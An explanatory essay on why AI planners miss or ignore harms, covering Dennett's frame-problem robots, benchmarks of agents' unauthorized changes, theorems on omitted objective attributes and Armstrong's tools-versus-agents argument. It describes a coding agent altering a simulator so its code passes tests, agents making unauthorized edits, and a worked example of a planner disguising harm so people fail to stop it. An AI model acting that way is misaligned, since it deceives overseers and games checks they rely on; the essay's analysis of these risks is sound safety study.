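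In practice, people tend to overestimate how many facts matter. Felli and Hazen reexamined a study of treatments for a throat cancer, in which surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The study had reported that the choice was sensitive to five of its inputs. Felli and Hazen calculated that perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. Information about the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five, was worth the most. These figures depend on the probabilities that Felli and Hazen assigned to each input, but they show that a possible change in the decision may not be worth preparing for if it is unlikely or would make little difference.

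The formula also assumes that people want the best average outcome. For people who want to avoid risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures: the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for the information.

### Dennett's three robots

The test works only on facts that the planner has thought of, and it requires a rough forecast of what each could change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

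The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, until the bomb goes off. A planner that calculated the value of information for every fact it knew would fail in the same way.

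Dennett imagines that his robot R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make an audible noise, a 0.999996 chance that the room will contain no live elephants, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Better predictions alone would not have saved the robot, because it would still have to find the prediction about the bomb in time. Dennett therefore treats the frame problem as more than a problem of prediction. He wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects what to consider without going through everything first.

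Dennett offered no solution. Some researchers gave their programs stereotyped scenarios that specified which features of a situation to watch. He thought that such programs did well in ordinary situations but could not recover from strange ones until a designer fixed them. People also overlook things, but Dennett suggested that they get by partly because they remember stories about other people's mistakes and check their progress as they go. Someone who writes an open-loop plan can draw on such stories but cannot check progress while the plan runs.

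Trained systems such as MuZero avoid R2D1's problem because they learn what affects the score without having to list what to ignore. This can work well for decisive outcomes that occur often, but a planner may never learn about rare ones, and nothing in this training directs it to consider harms that the score doesn't count.

### Missing a harm and giving it no weight

A planner can recommend a harmful plan because it doesn't predict the harm, or because it predicts the harm but gives it no weight. In the pseudocode from Karnofsky's emails with Tallinn, the first fault is an error in `prediction_function` and the second is an error in the utility function.

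A planner can disregard an outcome because its score ignores it or because its model fails to predict it, and fixing one fault does not fix the other. If a route planner's score ignores noise, a perfect noise forecast will not change its recommendations. If the score penalizes noise but the model treats every street as quiet, increasing the penalty will not change them either. The same is true of people. In his first conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn mentioned how many species humans have killed as a side effect of their activity. Better ecological predictions might have prevented some of these extinctions, but not the ones people expected and accepted.

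A faulty forecast and a faulty score can lead to the same plan, so the plan alone doesn't show which one needs fixing. If a tool makes explicit forecasts, users can check what it predicts the plan would do to the street. If it correctly predicts the noise, the fault is in the score. If a tool provides only value estimates, users have no forecast to check, and its developers would have to look for one inside it.

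Several benchmarks now separately measure harms that a task's success score leaves out. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent does what the user asked but also causes harm, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may not notice the damage because the task seems to have gone well.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether each model reached the goal and whether it changed anything without authorization. For example, a model might reply to a customer as requested, but also comment on a linked internal ticket. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included unauthorized changes. The 12.8% figure is somewhat misleading because it includes ambiguous requests. On those, the models should have asked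 a question first, but the program counted the goal as met whatever they did. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorized changes.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. We would expect this if a planner can be good at a task without attending to side effects. But the benchmark measures whether changes were authorized, not whether they were harmful, and it doesn't show why the models made unauthorized ones. A model that moved a meeting may have failed to predict that outside partners would receive new invitations, or it may have predicted this and moved the meeting anyway.

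*HarvestBench* (2026) tests more directly how much weight agents give to a harm. The agents' briefing lists the criteria for judging their crew, which don't include the treatment of animals. Avoiding harm to the animals uses fuel, so the benchmark can measure how much fuel an agent will give up to avoid it. The paper distinguishes this from an earlier test of whether a model mentions a harm without any cue. An agent that mentions the harm but won't use any fuel to avoid it has foreseen the harm and given it no weight.

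### What happens to attributes left out of a score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, harms left out of a planner's objective grow as the planner gets better at its task. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but a robot's objective counts only some of them. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. So if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

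Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value to them is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system's score counts only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with little of either:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
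|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first people gain, because revenue and engagement are so low that raising them reduces diversity and well-being only a little. After the middle stage, people lose. The last step raises the score by only about 0.1 but lowers the total value by almost 2.

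The loss stops at that point because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can be much worse. For any level of value, however low, a robot that fully optimizes a fixed, incomplete objective will end at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem applies when pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further gain in revenue is then worth less compared with what is given up for it. The theorem would not apply to an omitted attribute whose minimum people could easily live with.

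A system that cannot represent diversity, and so cannot foresee its loss, can still discover that replacing varied content with popular content raises revenue. It needs to predict only its score, and it may remove more diversity as those predictions improve.

In one of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine, the robot has to keep every attribute omitted from its score at its present level. A suitable score then rises only when people gain. But to meet this safety requirement, the robot has to predict its effects on everything people value, including things nobody has thought to list. It could skip those forecasts for the omitted attributes if it only had to raise its score.

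The other remedy is to let people revise the objective as the world changes. In the example, they could let the system raise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A planning tool could meet the second condition by planning one stage at a time. If users ask for a complete plan instead, the tool finishes optimizing before anyone sees a result.

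### How much a safe score would have to contain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left open how much information about people's wishes would make an objective safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower limit on that amount for objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The agent in the paper knows exactly how its actions affect the world, so any harm comes from its objective rather than from poor prediction.

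They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

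Their theorem says that a safe objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

Here v is the lowest acceptable level of performance, and q is roughly the level the agent would achieve if it maximized an objective unrelated to people's wishes. The probability that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome is p. When p is small, the objective has to cover many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unavailable.

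If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

That conclusion depends on how far people can generalize. The theorem assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is, but an instruction such as "keep the power on" covers many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if, for each group, the agent can reach either all of the outcomes or none. But a broad group should usually be easier to reach than any single outcome in it, which would lower the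 requirement.

They also prove that a limited agent can be useful even with a very crude objective. If a penalty keeps the agent's behavior close to a harmless starting policy, some objective, however little information it contains, leads to better results than that policy. This is similar to stopping the recommendation system at the middle stage. The proof doesn't show how to find that objective or how large to make the penalty.

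A score can also be wrong because it rewards the wrong things, even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step toward a goal can cause severe misalignment. For example, if a driver gets a small reward for every minute spent at a filling station, and a reward for completing a trip only once in a long while, the highest-scoring policy may be to stay at the station.

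### Plans that people would stop

A planner can't safely ignore some harms it doesn't score, because people's reactions to them can affect the outcomes it does score. If residents block the bridge road when the noise gets too bad, a planner that scores only travel time has to predict when they will do so. Armstrong made a more general version of this point in *Tools versus agents*, where he imagined a plan that tells people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude and so on. An agent could carry out the plan itself, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. The plan would therefore fail, so a competent tool would not propose it.

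Armstrong concluded that a tool would mostly produce plans that people would never want to stop, "at least, not until its too late". A reader commented under the post that the tool might mislead people into accepting a plan they would otherwise reject, or might propose more reasonable plans, because a plan that people refuse to carry out is a bad plan by the tool's own standard.

Which of these happens depends partly on how well people can detect harm. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 80 to the planner and nobody would stop it. A harmful plan is worth 100 if people finish it and nothing if they notice the harm and stop. If they would notice 90% of the time, the harmful plan is worth 10 on average, so the planner does better with the harmless one. If the planner can disguise the harm so that people notice it only 10% of the time, the harmful plan is worth 90 on average, which makes it the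 better choice for the planner. The harmless plan is better only when people would notice more than 20% of the time.

In either case, the planner needs some estimate of how people will react. This could be a value estimate. A planner trained on records of which plans people finished could learn to avoid or disguise harm without representing why people stopped the others. It also doesn't need to predict harms that appear only after it reaches its goal, because by then nobody can stop the plan.

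Another reader objected that Armstrong assumed people could not inspect the planner's reasoning, although many AI systems of the time represented their knowledge in a form people could read. Inspection would make disguise harder, which would favor the more hopeful reading. The objection is weaker for neural networks, because researchers need probes and interventions to find even simple forecasts in them.

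Armstrong's argument also assumes that the score depends on what people will actually do with the plan. Drexler proposes scoring advice as if the client will follow it. The planner would then gain nothing by disguising a harm, but it would also have no incentive to avoid harms that would make people stop following the plan. For example, it would have no reason to keep traffic away from the houses by the bridge unless someone included traffic noise in its score.
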